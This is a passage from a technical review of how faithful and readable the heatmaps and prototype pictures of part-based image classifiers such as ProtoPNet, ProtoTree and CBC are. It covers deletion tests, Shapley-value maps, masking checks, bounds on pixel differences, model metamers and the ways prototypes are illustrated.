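|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet with VGG19, cropped birds | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, cars | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree with ResNet-50, birds | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree with ResNet-50, cars | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

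The enlarged maps did worse than both alternatives in every row. ProtoTree's maps did especially poorly. ProtoTree sets every cell except the best one to zero before enlarging, so the hottest 2% of the image, about 1,000 pixels, is almost exactly the 32 by 32 square of that cell. Blackening up to the whole square had little more effect than blackening random pixels. The enlarged maps did better on the cropped photographs, probably because the bird fills most of the image.

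This error can make a sound model look biased. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted how many highlighted patches overlapped with the bird by less than 5%. With enlarged maps, 51.9% of ProtoTree's patches in test photographs seemed to show background, compared with 14.5% for SmoothGrads and 0.5% for PRP. The difference was small for ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, at 8.8% for enlarged maps and 8.0% for PRP. The PRP counts are reliable only if PRP locates the patches correctly, and a method that favoured contrast and texture would also highlight birds more than sky. However, the deletion test independently supports PRP's locations over those from the enlarged maps.

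The researchers also estimated the effective receptive field by deleting pixels. On the photographs that ProtoPNet's prototypes came from, deleting less than 2% of the pixels, chosen by PRP, cut the similarity by 80% with ResNet-50. The same drop took about 7% of the pixels for ProtoTree and for ProtoPNet with VGG19. A few pixels can therefore matter far more than the rest, even when the full receptive field covers the whole image.

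These percentages partly reflect the similarity formulas. ProtoPNet's score falls to 20% of its maximum at a squared distance of 0.19, while ProtoTree's exponential score reaches that level at 1.61. Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest that ProtoTree's prototypes cover larger areas because many classes share them, but the slower decline in its score could produce the same result. The choice of formula can't explain the difference between ProtoPNet's two extractors, which use the same one.

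### Dividing the match among all pixels

Wolf and colleagues compare the enlarged maps with formal requirements for explanations. One requirement is that a pixel without influence should receive a value of zero, and the enlarged map for their tiny network violates it. Another is completeness, which requires the pixel values to add up to the change in the model's output. Enlarged maps fail this too, since they repeat a cell's score over many pixels instead of dividing it among them. The lack of completeness is a serious fault only if someone reads the colours as contributions to the output.

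Their replacement, ProtoPFaith, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and meet all of these requirements. To calculate a pixel's Shapley value, one adds the pixel to a set of other pixels, measures how much the distance to the prototype changes, and averages this over all possible sets:

$$\psi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\big(g(S\cup\{i\})-g(S)\big).$$

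$P$ is the set of all pixels, and $g(S)$ is the distance when every pixel outside $S$ is set to a fixed baseline value. The number of sets doubles with each additional pixel, so Wolf and colleagues use an approximation that passes means and variances through the network instead of individual images. It treats the signals within the network as independent and normally distributed. They also remove ProtoPNet's logarithm, so that the class scores depend linearly on the distances.

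The choice of baseline affects the map. A pixel that already has the baseline value gets a Shapley value of zero, because replacing it changes nothing. With a black baseline, the empty background of a handwritten digit would get no credit, even though a thin vertical stroke matches a component partly because the pixels beside the stroke are black.

In a deletion test on the prototypes' own training photographs, deleting ProtoPFaith's top pixels changed the distance far more than deleting those of the enlarged maps. ProtoPFaith scored −3.72 for birds, −1.85 for dogs and −8.82 for chest X-rays, while the enlarged maps scored −0.0004, −0.0018 and −0.0014 (lower is better). The ratios are enormous mainly because deleting the enlarged maps' pixels had almost no effect, so they don't mean that ProtoPFaith's maps are thousands of times more accurate.

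The new maps are also harder to read because they cover most of the bird and large parts of the background. Wolf and colleagues conclude that the prototypes depend on most of the image. This seems to conflict with the finding that less than 2% of the pixels can account for most of a ProtoPNet score. The models and formulas differ, but both results could hold for the same network if a few pixels influence the score strongly and thousands of others influence it weakly. A small box would then show the most important region but leave out much of what the score depends on.

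### Drawing the whole receptive field

*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* makes its heatmaps by assigning each cell's score to every pixel in that cell's receptive field. Where fields overlap, each pixel keeps the highest score. In the digit model, this method would turn a single hot cell into a block of 9 by 9 pixels in the correct place.

The method treats all pixels within a cell's receptive field alike. It guarantees that pixels outside the field had no influence on the cell, but not that every pixel inside did. It is therefore useful only if receptive fields are small, so PixPNet, the model built around the method, takes its features from an earlier layer of the extractor.

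The paper tests the maps by starting with a random image and restoring the original pixels in order of their heatmap values. The table shows what percentage of the pixels had to be restored for the prototype to regain its original score. PRP's code supports only ResNets, so the table has no PRP values for VGG.

| Extractor, cut off at | Mean receptive field | Accuracy on birds | Receptive-field map | Enlarged map | PRP |
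|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, second stage | 15.4 | 57.2 | 4.1 | 96.8 | 25.4 |
| VGG13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7 | 75.3 | 13.0 | 84.1 | – |
| VGG16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5 | 79.8 | 32.0 | 55.5 | – |
| ResNet-50, third stage | 69.8 | 76.6 | 72.8 | 97.8 | 100.0 |

The receptive-field map did best in every row, but PRP's results were mixed. On ResNet-50, PRP was no better than enlarging, which contradicts the deletion tests. One possible reason is that PixPNet uses cosine distance, while PRP's rule for dividing relevance among channels assumes squared differences.

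The paper describes PixPNet as the only model of its kind that truly localises object parts. This can't apply to its most accurate version, which reaches 81.8% accuracy with a mean receptive field of 100% of the image. If every cell depends on the whole image, the method assigns each score to the whole image, and every pixel gets the same maximum value. The VGG13 version has a mean receptive field of less than 10% and is about six points less accurate.

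### A masking check

Anyone who can run the model can test a particular hot spot with two masks. One mask covers the hot area, and the other covers everything else. The tester runs the original image and each masked version through the model, each time recording the detection value in the cell that was hottest for the original image.

| Hot area covered | Everything else covered | Likely explanation |
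|---|---|---|
| Value falls | Value stays | The hot area caused the match |
| Value falls | Value falls | The hot area matters, but so do its surroundings |
| Value stays | Value falls | The cause is mostly outside the hot area |
| Value stays | Value stays | Either region is enough, or the covering itself matches the component |

Reading the same cell is important because the map's maximum can move, for example to the other vertical stroke of a 0.

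The covering can also create false results. A black rectangle has edges that the extractor may respond to, and black changes nothing where a digit's background is already black. Repeating the check with grey, noise and a blurred copy of the image helps, as does covering an area of the same size elsewhere for comparison. If the temperature is low, or the score has a sharp peak like ProtoPNet's, almost any covering produces a large drop. The drop for the hot area is then informative only if it is clearly larger than the drop for the comparison area.

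In the digit model, the check also reveals the displacement. For the cell in the bottom right corner, the enlarged map paints a square of 4 by 4 pixels, but only 9 of them are among the 81 pixels that the cell depends on. Covering this square may therefore have little effect even if the match is real. The test should instead cover the full window, from pixel 18 to pixel 26 in both directions. Covering everything outside that window must leave the cell's value unchanged. If the value changes, the coordinates or the code contain a mistake.

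## When can a component learned in input space be read as a part?

Masking can show which pixels produced a match, but a reader also needs to know what pattern the component represents. An input-space component can be read as the picture its pixels form only if the images that match it also look like it. When they do, a hot cell for a component that shows a loop should mean that the image has a loop there. In a shallow model, the similarity formula limits how different a matching image can look from the component. A feature extractor removes that limit, so readers have to check the resemblance on examples.

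### How far a matching image can differ from the component

Suppose a shallow model compares a component of $n$ pixels with an equally large piece of an image and uses $P = \exp(-d^2/\sigma)$. Solving for the distance gives the root-mean-square difference per pixel, a kind of average in which large differences count more:

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt n} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma}{n}\,\ln\frac{1}{P}}.$$

The full-size digit components of 2024 have 784 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and their temperature started at 58. The table shows how different an image can be at that temperature. The last column gives the number of pixels that could switch between black and white if all the others matched exactly.

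| Detection probability of at least | Largest squared distance | Largest root-mean-square difference | Pixels that could flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 6.1 | 0.09 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 20.7 | 0.16 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 40.2 | 0.23 | 40 |

A value of 0.9 requires the image and the component to look nearly the same, but at 0.5 they can differ by a whole stroke. For example, the bar through a European seven might be 8 pixels long and 2 pixels thick, or 16 pixels. If a component shows a seven without the bar, an otherwise identical seven with the bar still gets $\exp(-16/58) = 0.76$. A black image gets 0.18 from a component with 100 white pixels and the rest black.

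Training changes the temperature, so the table holds only for a component whose temperature is still 58. The difference that a score allows depends on the temperature per pixel, $\sigma/n$. A patch of 7 by 7 pixels has only 49 pixels, so at $\sigma = 58$ a score of 0.9 would allow a root-mean-square difference of 0.35, and no patch could score below 0.43. To give the same guarantee as the full-size component, the patch would need a temperature of $58 \times 49/784$, or about 3.6.

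Grey areas in a component are easy to misread. If a component's pixel has the value $\kappa$ and someone erases an image pixel by changing it from $x$ to 0, the squared distance changes by

$$\kappa^2 - (x-\kappa)^2 = x(2\kappa - x).$$

Erasing a white pixel therefore makes the match worse only if $\kappa$ is above 0.5. Suppose a component is an average of many sevens, 40% of which have a bar, so the bar appears as a grey stroke with value 0.4. A white pixel there adds 0.36 to the squared distance, while a black pixel adds 0.16. The component therefore matches sevens without a bar slightly better, by about 6% for 16 pixels at $\sigma = 58$, even though the grey bar is visible in it.

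### Why a feature extractor removes the limit

With a feature extractor, the same calculation limits how much the features can differ. It limits how much the pixels can differ only if different pixels always produce sufficiently different features, which CBC does not require. Two images with identical features must give a detection probability of 1, even if they look different.

Extractors can map different inputs to the same features in several ways. If an extractor turns 49 pixels into 32 numbers, infinitely many patches must share the same features, because no continuous function can map every point of a 49-dimensional space to a different point in 32 dimensions. Activation functions can also merge inputs. The 2019 digit extractors use Swish, which multiplies each number by a value between 0 and 1 that rises with the number, so both −0.5 and −2.5 become about −0.19. The 2019 models then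 compare features by cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the feature vector and so merges still more images.

The limit would return if the extractor $f$ satisfied

$$\|f(x) - f(\kappa)\| \ge m\,\|x - \kappa\| \quad \text{for every image } x,$$

with a known constant $m > 0$. For an exponential of the squared feature distance, it follows that

$$\frac{\|x-\kappa\|}{\sqrt n} \le \frac{1}{m}\sqrt{\frac{\sigma}{n}\,\ln\frac{1}{P}}.$$

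This is the limit for the shallow model when $m = 1$, and images can differ twice as much at the same score when $m = 0.5$.

This condition conflicts with the reason for using an extractor. Moving a vertical stroke 2 pixels wide and 20 pixels long by 2 pixels to the right changes 80 pixels, so a shallow model at $\sigma = 58$ gives the moved stroke a score of only 0.25. Suppose an extractor raises that score to 0.9 at the same temperature. The squared feature distance is then 6.1, so $m^2$ can be at most 6.1/80, which makes $m$ at most 0.28. With this $m$, the formula allows a squared pixel distance of at least 80 at a score of 0.9. Erasing the stroke changes only 40 pixels, so the formula no longer rules out a score of 0.9 for an image without the stroke.

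A useful condition would have to replace pixel distance with a measure of how different two images look to a person. This measure would count a moved stroke as a small change and a missing stroke as a large one. No simple formula does this reliably, so whether a component can be read as a part has to be tested by experiment.

In 2019, Saralajew and colleagues constrained their digit extractors by fixing the length of each convolutional filter at 1, so that a single filter's output can't change by more than the pixels or features under it do. This ensures only that similar inputs give similar outputs, whereas reading a component as a part requires that similar features come from similar images.

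The 2024 version of CBC has the same gap in its robustness guarantees. Saralajew and colleagues proved how much an image can change before a shallow CBC's predicted class changes. When the CBC uses a feature extractor, their analysis applies only to changes in the features.

### What the components of digit models look like

The full-size components of the 2019 Siamese models started as random pixels and came to resemble digits. This also happened in the model with nine components for ten digits, which recognised a 1 mainly by how little it resembled an 8. That model's use of the component resembling an 8 matches its appearance, because the model treats it as evidence for an 8 and against a 1.

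Saralajew and colleagues call something interpretable if it has a meaning to experts. A digit-shaped component meets this standard, but it is a whole digit rather than part of one. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), one reviewer objected that Saralajew and colleagues promise generic parts, but their digit components look like digits and their components for photographs look like training examples. Another suspected that the model might find the centres of clusters in the data and assign each image to the nearest one. These objections seem fair for the full-size components. The patch components resemble strokes, arcs and line endings, so they are better evidence of learned parts.

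Another reviewer thought MNIST was too simple and too well studied for judging interpretability, and doubted that the approach was relevant to data such as GTSRB (photographs of traffic signs) or CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles). *New Prototype Concepts in Classification Learning*, Saralajew's (2020) doctoral thesis, later evaluated the methods on both. Traffic signs are a promising intermediate case because the border and the symbol are separate, standardised parts. The animals in CIFAR-10 appear in many poses, so a component has no single outline to copy.

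In their published reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, the researchers argued that a Siamese arrangement isn't necessary and that their ImageNet components are similarly interpretable without it. But those components have no pixels, and the pictures of them are crops from training photographs. A crop always looks realistic, so a clear crop isn't evidence that training produced an interpretable component.

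The shallow models of 2024 make training easier to study directly, because they have no extractor between the component and the image. Saralajew and colleagues trained them for 40 passes through the data, starting from random pixels, and found three effects on the components.

**Repetition.** The original CBC learned identical zeros and repeated other digits too. Only its components showing a one differed from each other. The revised CBC learned two ways of writing a five but also repeated some components. In very large shallow models, components often converged to the same point. Repeated components are as readable as unique ones, but their heatmaps look like independent confirmation even though they are copies of the same map.

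The researchers found the diverged components of the plain-distance models by looking at them. The picture of such a component accurately shows its pixels but doesn't show a useful pattern, so the component's heatmap has no clear meaning.

An RBF network also scores classes by adding up weighted detection probabilities, but its weights can take any value. Requiring each class's weights to be positive and add up to 1 made the components easier to recognise, although some were still repeated. With plain distances, this restriction lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 72.3%.

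Requiring the weights to be positive and add up to 1 helps, probably because the score is then a weighted average of detection probabilities. It can be high only if the image closely matches the components that have most of the weight. With unrestricted weights of 500 and −500, two components with detection probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 give a class a score of 5, even if neither component resembles a digit.

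### Two ways of writing a seven

Saralajew and colleagues give the most detailed example of readable parts, a shallow patch model in which they found separate descriptions of the American and the European seven. The model recognises the American seven by a corner at the upper right and the absence of circles. One component represents the corner and two represent circles. The researchers explain that the absence of circles helps distinguish the seven from a nine, which can have a similar corner and stem but has a loop at the top.

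For the European seven, the researchers describe three other components. Component 3 detects the cross in the middle, where the bar passes through the stem. Component 6 detects whether a line ends on the left, and component 17 detects whether the image contains an upside-down T. As with the American seven, curves count against the class.

On the example digits, green boxes mark components that should be present and red boxes mark the others. According to the paper, the split between the two styles becomes obvious when one draws several correctly classified sevens for each description.

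Some of the components may overlap. If a 7 by 7 window ends just below the bar, the bar and the stem above it look like an upside-down T, so components 3 and 17 could respond to the same crossing from slightly different positions. A European seven also has two line endings on the left, one on its top stroke and one on its bar. Only the map before pooling shows which one component 6 responded to.

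The limit on pixel differences doesn't apply directly to this model, because with its plain tangent distance a patch can score 1 even if it looks different from the published picture of $w$.

One can restore the limit by drawing, for each hot cell, the patch in the permitted range that is nearest to the image patch $x$. A score of at least $P$ means that $x$ is no further than $\sigma \ln(1/P)$ from this patch. If the nearest patch still shows a cross, the heatmap supports the reading "cross", but if it shows a plain stroke, the range is too wide for that name. The nearest patch can have pixel values below 0 or above 1 because the researchers did not restrict the pixels of these components.

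The people who named the components could see both the patches and the marked digits, so the names are less certain than they seem. A vague patch is easier to call a corner when a green box surrounds the corner of a seven. The researchers acknowledge that interpreting components is complex and requires expert knowledge, and that the user's expectations could largely shape the result, especially for deep models.

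### Why training can produce a recognisable picture

In a shallow model, training changes a component in a simple way. To raise the detection probability on an image $x_i$, it moves the component $\kappa$ straight towards that image. To lower it, it moves the component straight away. Let $a_i$ be the strength of this effect, positive for images that attract the component and negative for images that repel it. When the effects balance and their sum isn't zero,

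$$\sum_i a_i(x_i - \kappa) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \kappa = \frac{\sum_i a_i x_i}{\sum_i a_i}.$$

Apart from the limits on pixel values, the component is a weighted combination of training images. If most of the weights are positive and belong to one digit, the component looks like a blurred version of that digit. If attraction and repulsion nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the component can end up far from every image. This may be one way components diverge. The formula does not apply if training stops early, or if the loss reaches zero on all images and the component stops moving.

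In a Siamese model, the corresponding balance holds for features. Training moves the component's pixels only in ways that change its features. If the extractor doesn't respond to some fine noise from the component's random start, that noise can remain visible in the picture without affecting the heatmap.

Limiting pixels to values between 0 and 1 does little to make a component readable. It makes every component a valid image, but random noise in that range is a valid image too. Saralajew and colleagues imposed the limit on the pixel components of both the 2019 and the 2024 digit models, except for the components with permitted directions. The patches for the seven were still recognisable without the limit.

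Starting values don't explain the digit-like components either, since these components began as random numbers. Starting values may matter for the ImageNet CBC, whose components began as pieces of training photographs. If such a component still matches a recognisable patch after training, training may have changed it little.

Simple data probably does a lot to make components recognisable. MNIST digits are white on black, centred and similar in size, so an average of several threes still looks like a three, whereas an average of photographs of dogs in different poses is a brown blur. For photographs, the weighted combination would therefore be hard to recognise even in a shallow model, where the limit on pixel differences holds.

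Another likely cause is that the 2019 extractors were shallow, with at most four layers. The digit models were trained on simple data, so they cannot show how much depth matters by itself. Experiments with photographs are a better test of this.

### Images that match only for a network

A model metamer is an image that researchers adjust until its values in a chosen layer of a trained network nearly match those of a reference image. If people see the same object in both images, the network and people are insensitive to similar differences, but if the metamer looks like noise, the network is insensitive to differences that people notice.

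*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes how Feather and colleagues (2023) introduced this test. They made metamers from successive layers of more than a dozen image networks, including AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, and asked people to sort the metamers into 16 classes. People could recognise some metamers from early layers, but those from deep layers resembled noise, and people did little better than chance (about 6%) at sorting them. The same happened with two networks for recognising spoken words, where listeners chose from 793 words.

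A Siamese component is closely related to a metamer because in both cases gradient descent adjusts pixels until their features match those of real images. The experiment therefore suggests that components trained in pixel space through a network such as ResNet-50 could look like noise and still match photographs almost perfectly. The analogy isn't exact, because a metamer has to match one image in a fixed network, while a component has to match many images and its extractor can change during training. Matching many images could remove accidental details, but joint training also makes it easier for a strange-looking component to match, since the extractor can adapt to it.

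Later work shows that the search method affects how recognisable the images are. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compared metamers with images from a gradient-free search for pictures that differ strongly from a reference but keep a unit's response. It then tested how well other networks could classify both kinds of image. For standard networks, metamers from late layers became much harder to classify, as expected. The images from the gradient-free search became easier to classify, even though they lay farther from their reference images than the metamers did.

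A network can treat both recognisable and unrecognisable images as equivalent to the same reference, so a metamer is only one example of the images it treats this way. Likewise, a component shows only one of the inputs that can match it. A noise-like component doesn't prove that the model responds to noise in real photographs, because its best matches there may all contain a beak. Even when a component is clear, some of its matches may look different.

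*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that metamers from the late layers of single networks are unrecognisable. It also optimises one image for several networks, switching networks every few steps. With a suitable procedure, this can produce natural-looking, recognisable metamers even for late layers. The paper attributes this to the image having to match what the networks share rather than the peculiarities of one network. Training a component through several extractors might therefore make it easier to read, but it would also multiply the compute needed for Siamese training.

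Feature visualisations raise a similar concern. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose feature visualisations show arbitrary pictures while the networks behave normally on ordinary images. An input-space component is harder to separate from the model's behaviour in this way, because the model uses it in every comparison. But the extractor could still process the component differently from a photograph and produce similar final features. One can check for this by comparing the component's features with those of its best matches at every layer of the extractor. If they are similar only in the last layer, the component's appearance is a poor guide to what the photographs have in common.

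### Robust features and decoders

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to tiny changes by training it on images altered to fool it. Of the methods that Feather and colleagues tried, it made metamers easiest to recognise. The others included self-supervised learning, training on images with altered textures, and filtering out fine detail. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* reports that none of them fully closed the gap between networks and people.

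Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reported a related result in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. When they adjusted an image to match a photograph's features in a network, the image came to look like the photograph if the network was adversarially trained, but not if it was a standard network.

Robust features make a component more likely to be readable. If changing an image by a distance $e$ can change its features by at most $Le$, then moving the features by a distance $D$ requires changing the image by at least $D/L$. In a standard network, $L$ can be very large, so a nearly invisible change can turn the features of noise into those of a beak. If $L$ is small, the change has to be larger and is more likely to be visible. A small $L$ doesn't restore the guarantee of the shallow model, because two different images may already have the same features, so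 a component's matches may still not look like it.

A decoder can also produce clear pictures. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) stored prototypes as features and trained a second network, the decoder, to turn features back into images. These pictures can look clean regardless of the prototype, because a decoder trained only on digits tends to produce something digit-like from almost any features.

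The model compares the image with the stored prototype, not with the decoder's picture of it. To check how closely the two agree, one can pass the picture back through the extractor and measure its similarity to the prototype. If the similarity is low, the picture shows something else. A high similarity means the model would count the picture as a match, but many other pictures might match just as well.

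### Conditions for reading a map

A component's picture is a good guide to its heatmap if it meets four conditions. The table shows which follow from the formula and which require an experiment.

| Condition | Shallow model, squared distance | Shallow model, tangent distance | Siamese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recognise the component without its map | ask people | ask people, and show the permitted variations too | ask people |
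| Its best matches share the visible pattern | follows for high scores if $\sigma/n$ is small | holds for the nearest patch in the permitted range | inspect matches |
| Removing the pattern lowers the detection probability | calculate from the pixels | calculate, including the permitted directions | edit images and measure |
| Retraining produces a similar component | retrain and compare pixels | retrain and compare the permitted ranges | retrain and compare pixels and maps |

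Researchers should test recognition by asking people to name the component before they see any heatmap or matching image. If most of them independently write "corner", the name has some support, but a mix of "corner", "hook" and "seven" means the picture is too ambiguous for a precise reading. The answers should also be specific enough to be wrong, unlike "some kind of edge", which would fit almost any patch of a digit.

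The best matches should come from images outside the training set, with only one match per image so that a single unusual digit can't fill the list. A heatmap also colours places with moderate scores, so the top ten matches are not enough. A sample of cells scoring around 0.5 shows whether those places still contain the pattern. Checking for corners that the component missed is equally useful, since a component that matches only thick corners is better named "thick corner".

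Removing the pattern requires a more precise edit than covering a hot area. For the cross in a seven, one would erase the bar, leave the stem intact, and compare the result with erasing a similar number of white pixels elsewhere in the cell's window. Conversely, drawing a bar on an American seven should raise the score.

The expected drop in score depends on the temperature. At $\sigma = 58$, if a full-size component matches an image exactly, erasing a bar of 16 white pixels lowers the score only from 1 to 0.76, although the component clearly contains the bar. In a tangent-distance model, the drop can be zero if the permitted directions include making the bar fainter. Calling the component a "cross" would then be too narrow, even if $w$ shows a perfect cross.

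Retraining tests whether a component is a stable feature of the data or an accident of one run. The order of components changes between runs, so one first has to pair them so that their total difference is smallest. Patches may also need a shift of a pixel or two, because the same corner can end up in a different place within the patch. Each run of a Siamese model learns its own feature extractor, which makes comparing features between runs meaningless, but one can still compare the components' pixels and their heatmaps on the same test images.

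Accuracy is only weak evidence of this stability. In the 2024 experiments with plain distances and one shared temperature, five runs of the original CBC had a mean accuracy of 71.9% with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. The standard deviation for the revised CBC was 0.6 points. The original model's runs evidently reached solutions of very different quality, but the revised model's runs could have learned different parts and still reached similar accuracy.

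A component that appears in only one of five runs can still have a correct heatmap if it meets the other conditions. The heatmap then shows what that model detects. It is weak evidence that the digit has a natural part of that shape, because the other four models classified the same digits without that component.

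## What can be shown for a component that exists only in feature space?

A feature-space component has no pixels, so researchers illustrate it with training-photograph patches whose features resemble it. How much a patch explains depends on how closely it matches the component and which of the patch's properties the model responds to.

### Why large models give up pixel components

The main reason is the amount of computation in training, since the extractor has to process all the pixel components again at every step. With eight patches of a digit, this adds little computation. With 5,000 components and 100 photographs per step, the extractor would process 5,100 pictures instead of 100. After training, the model can store the components' features, so the extra computation is no longer needed.

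Full-size pixel components also take up much more storage than feature components, but for patches the difference is much smaller. A ResNet-50 turns a patch of 64 by 64 pixels into 2 by 2 cells, so a component needs 12,288 pixel values instead of 8,192 feature values.

A decoder could turn stored features into pictures, but Chen and colleagues report that an earlier prototype model's decoder failed to produce realistic images when trained on natural photographs. They use patches of training images instead.

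### The ImageNet CBC

For their 2019 ImageNet model, Saralajew and colleagues used a pretrained ResNet-50 with fixed weights and trained only the components and the reasoning probabilities. They cut the 5,000 starting components from the centre of training images, five for each class, and gave each one a positive reasoning probability of at most 0.25 for every class except its own.

The finished model had a top-5 accuracy of 82.4%, meaning the correct class was among its five highest-scoring classes for that share of the test images. AlexNet, a network from 2012, reached 82.8%, and a ResNet-50 with its usual final layer reaches about 93%. The CBC was therefore around ten percentage points less accurate than an ordinary classifier on the same kind of features. The researchers had not tuned its settings or augmented the training images, and they expected further work to improve it.

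Many components support several classes, like the one shared by the dalmatian and the giant panda. The component with the fifth-highest positive reasoning probability for the dalmatian is also important for the hyena, the snow leopard and the English setter. One of the trolleybus's components also supports the trolley car.

A list of classes like this can help interpret a component. Dalmatians, snow leopards, and many hyenas and English setters have dark marks on a lighter coat, so the dalmatian's fifth component may respond to spots. A single crop of spotted fur would fit "short hair" or "black and white" just as well as "spots".

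Negative reasoning, which supplies most of this model's evidence, is harder to illustrate. An average component is strong positive evidence for about one of the thousand classes and strong negative evidence for about 556, so its low scores matter for far more classes than its high ones. The best-matching patch shows only what a high score looks like. Readers would also need patches with low and middling scores to see how a patch that scores 0.1 differs from one that scores 0.4.

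### Back-projection, projection and galleries

Saralajew and colleagues used back-projection to illustrate the ImageNet model's components, cropping each component's best-matching patch from the training photographs. This doesn't change the component, but even the best match can be poor. They labelled the published crops with reasoning probabilities instead of detection probabilities, so a reader can't tell how well each crop matches.

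Showing the closest training patch can mislead even when it matches the component fairly well. Suppose the detection probability is $\exp(-d^2)$ and the closest training patch lies at a squared distance of 0.3 from the component, so its detection probability is 0.74. A patch of a new image might also score 0.74 but lie on the opposite side of the component in feature space. The squared distance between the two patches is then 1.2, and their similarity by the same formula is 0.30. A display that pairs them would suggest that they resemble each other, although the model compared each patch only with the component.

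ProtoPNet avoids this problem through projection, which replaces each prototype $p_j$ with the features of the nearest training patch:

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in Z_j} \|z - p_j\|.$$

$Z_j$ contains the features of all patches from photographs of the prototype's own class. After this step, the prototype and the patch have identical features, so the score measures the similarity between two actual patches. In the example above, the new image would now score 0.30. The extractor must stay fixed afterwards, because changing it would change the patch's features but not the stored prototype. ProtoPNet's last training stage therefore adjusts only the weights between prototypes and classes.

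Projection moves the prototypes, which can change the model's predictions. To keep these moves small, Chen and colleagues add a cluster cost to the training loss. The cluster cost is low when every training photograph has a patch close to at least one prototype of its class. But a low cluster cost doesn't force every prototype to be close to a patch. If nine of a bird's ten prototypes cover all its photographs, the tenth can lie far from any patch, and projection then moves it a long way.

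Chen and colleagues also prove a condition under which a correct answer survives projection. Each prototype must move only a short way compared with its distance from the nearest patch of the image, and that patch must still be the nearest one afterwards. A constant $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets how far the prototypes may move. If each class has $m$ prototypes, the correct class's score can then fall by at most

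$$\Delta = m \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big),$$

and any other class's score can rise by at most the same amount. The answer is safe if the correct class leads by at least $2\Delta$.

This guarantee is weak in practice. The product inside the logarithm is always greater than 2, so with ten prototypes per class the required lead is more than $20 \ln 2$, or about 13.9. For comparison, the head and wing of the red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.5 and 4.4 against their prototypes. The proof also requires that a prototype have no effect on the scores of other classes, which is only approximately true of a trained ProtoPNet. The guarantee covers only the predicted label, so the patch may not show what the prototype had learned before projection.

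PIP-Net has no stored prototypes to project, so its developers illustrate each prototype with a gallery of the training patches that score highest. In 2024, Saralajew and colleagues did the same for their photograph CBC, showing the top ten patches for each component. A gallery can rule out some readings. If it contains beaks of many colours, for instance, the component probably doesn't depend on one particular colour.

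A gallery is less informative when all its patches come from one species. Chen and colleagues found that the patches nearest to one prototype were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and those nearest to another were all yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers. This is good evidence that the prototypes respond consistently on ordinary photographs. But albatross heads are alike in colour, shape and texture, so the gallery can't show which of these the prototype depends on.

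*This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents ProtoConcepts, a method in which the model itself represents each prototype by several training patches, because a single pair often doesn't show whether the network is comparing colour or shape. If the patches have the same shade of blue but different shapes, the network is more likely comparing colour. Ma and colleagues added the method to a range of existing networks and reported comparable accuracy.

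| Method | Effect on the component | Guarantee | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-projection | none | no training patch matches better | how good the match is, and what it is based on |
| Projection | takes on the patch's features | the patch matches exactly | which property of the patch matters |
| Gallery | none | the patches shown have the highest scores | which shared property matters, and what weaker matches look like |

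All three methods also depend on cropping the correct area of the photograph, which enlarged heatmaps do unreliably.

### Testing which property matters

Looking at a patch from a white pelican, a person can't tell whether the prototype responds to the white neck, the orange of the beak or the beak's shape. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, tested this by changing one visual property of an image at a time and measuring how much the similarity score fell. They made five versions of each image:

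- For contrast, they blended the image with a uniform grey.
- For saturation, they blended it with its own grayscale version.
- For hue, they shifted the colours, so that a blue bird became purple.
- For shape, they warped the image along a sine wave.
- For texture, they smoothed away fine detail with a denoising filter.

The property's importance for that image is $g - \hat g$, where $g$ is the original score and $\hat g$ is the score after the change. The researchers read both scores from the same cell of the map. They also set the strength of the five changes so that each shifted the network's features by the same amount on average. Otherwise, a property could seem important just because they had changed it more.

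To describe a prototype in general, they averaged these differences over all training images, weighting each image by its original score. Suppose three images score 4, 3 and 0.2, and a change of hue lowers the scores by 1.0, 0.6 and 0. The plain average is 0.53, but the weighted average is 0.81 because the third image, which lacks the part, has very little weight.

Nauta and colleagues applied the test to a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes for the 200 bird species. Contrast and saturation had only a moderate influence, while the importance of hue, shape and texture varied widely between prototypes. Four prototypes for the white pelican looked almost the same to a person, but on one test photograph the first depended mainly on shape and contrast, two others on hue and the fourth on texture.

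Some patches would have led a reader to mislabel their heatmaps. One seemed to show webbed feet, but hue mattered much more to the prototype than shape, and the best matches from other species confirmed that it responded to red feet. Another showed a red eye, but the colour had little influence, and the prototype also matched birds with black eyes. The matches shared a pattern of light and dark stripes around the eye.

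A prototype's general description does not always hold for a particular hot spot. For one prototype, shape was the most important property overall, but some test images matched it mainly because of their hue, texture or contrast.

Nauta and colleagues also compared pairs of prototypes of the same species. Of the 9,000 pairs, 63 were identical, presumably because projection had given both prototypes the same patch. Another 93 were very close in feature space, and most of these had similar importance scores. The researchers call these pairs "visually similar", but they measured similarity with the network's own features, which may not match what people see.

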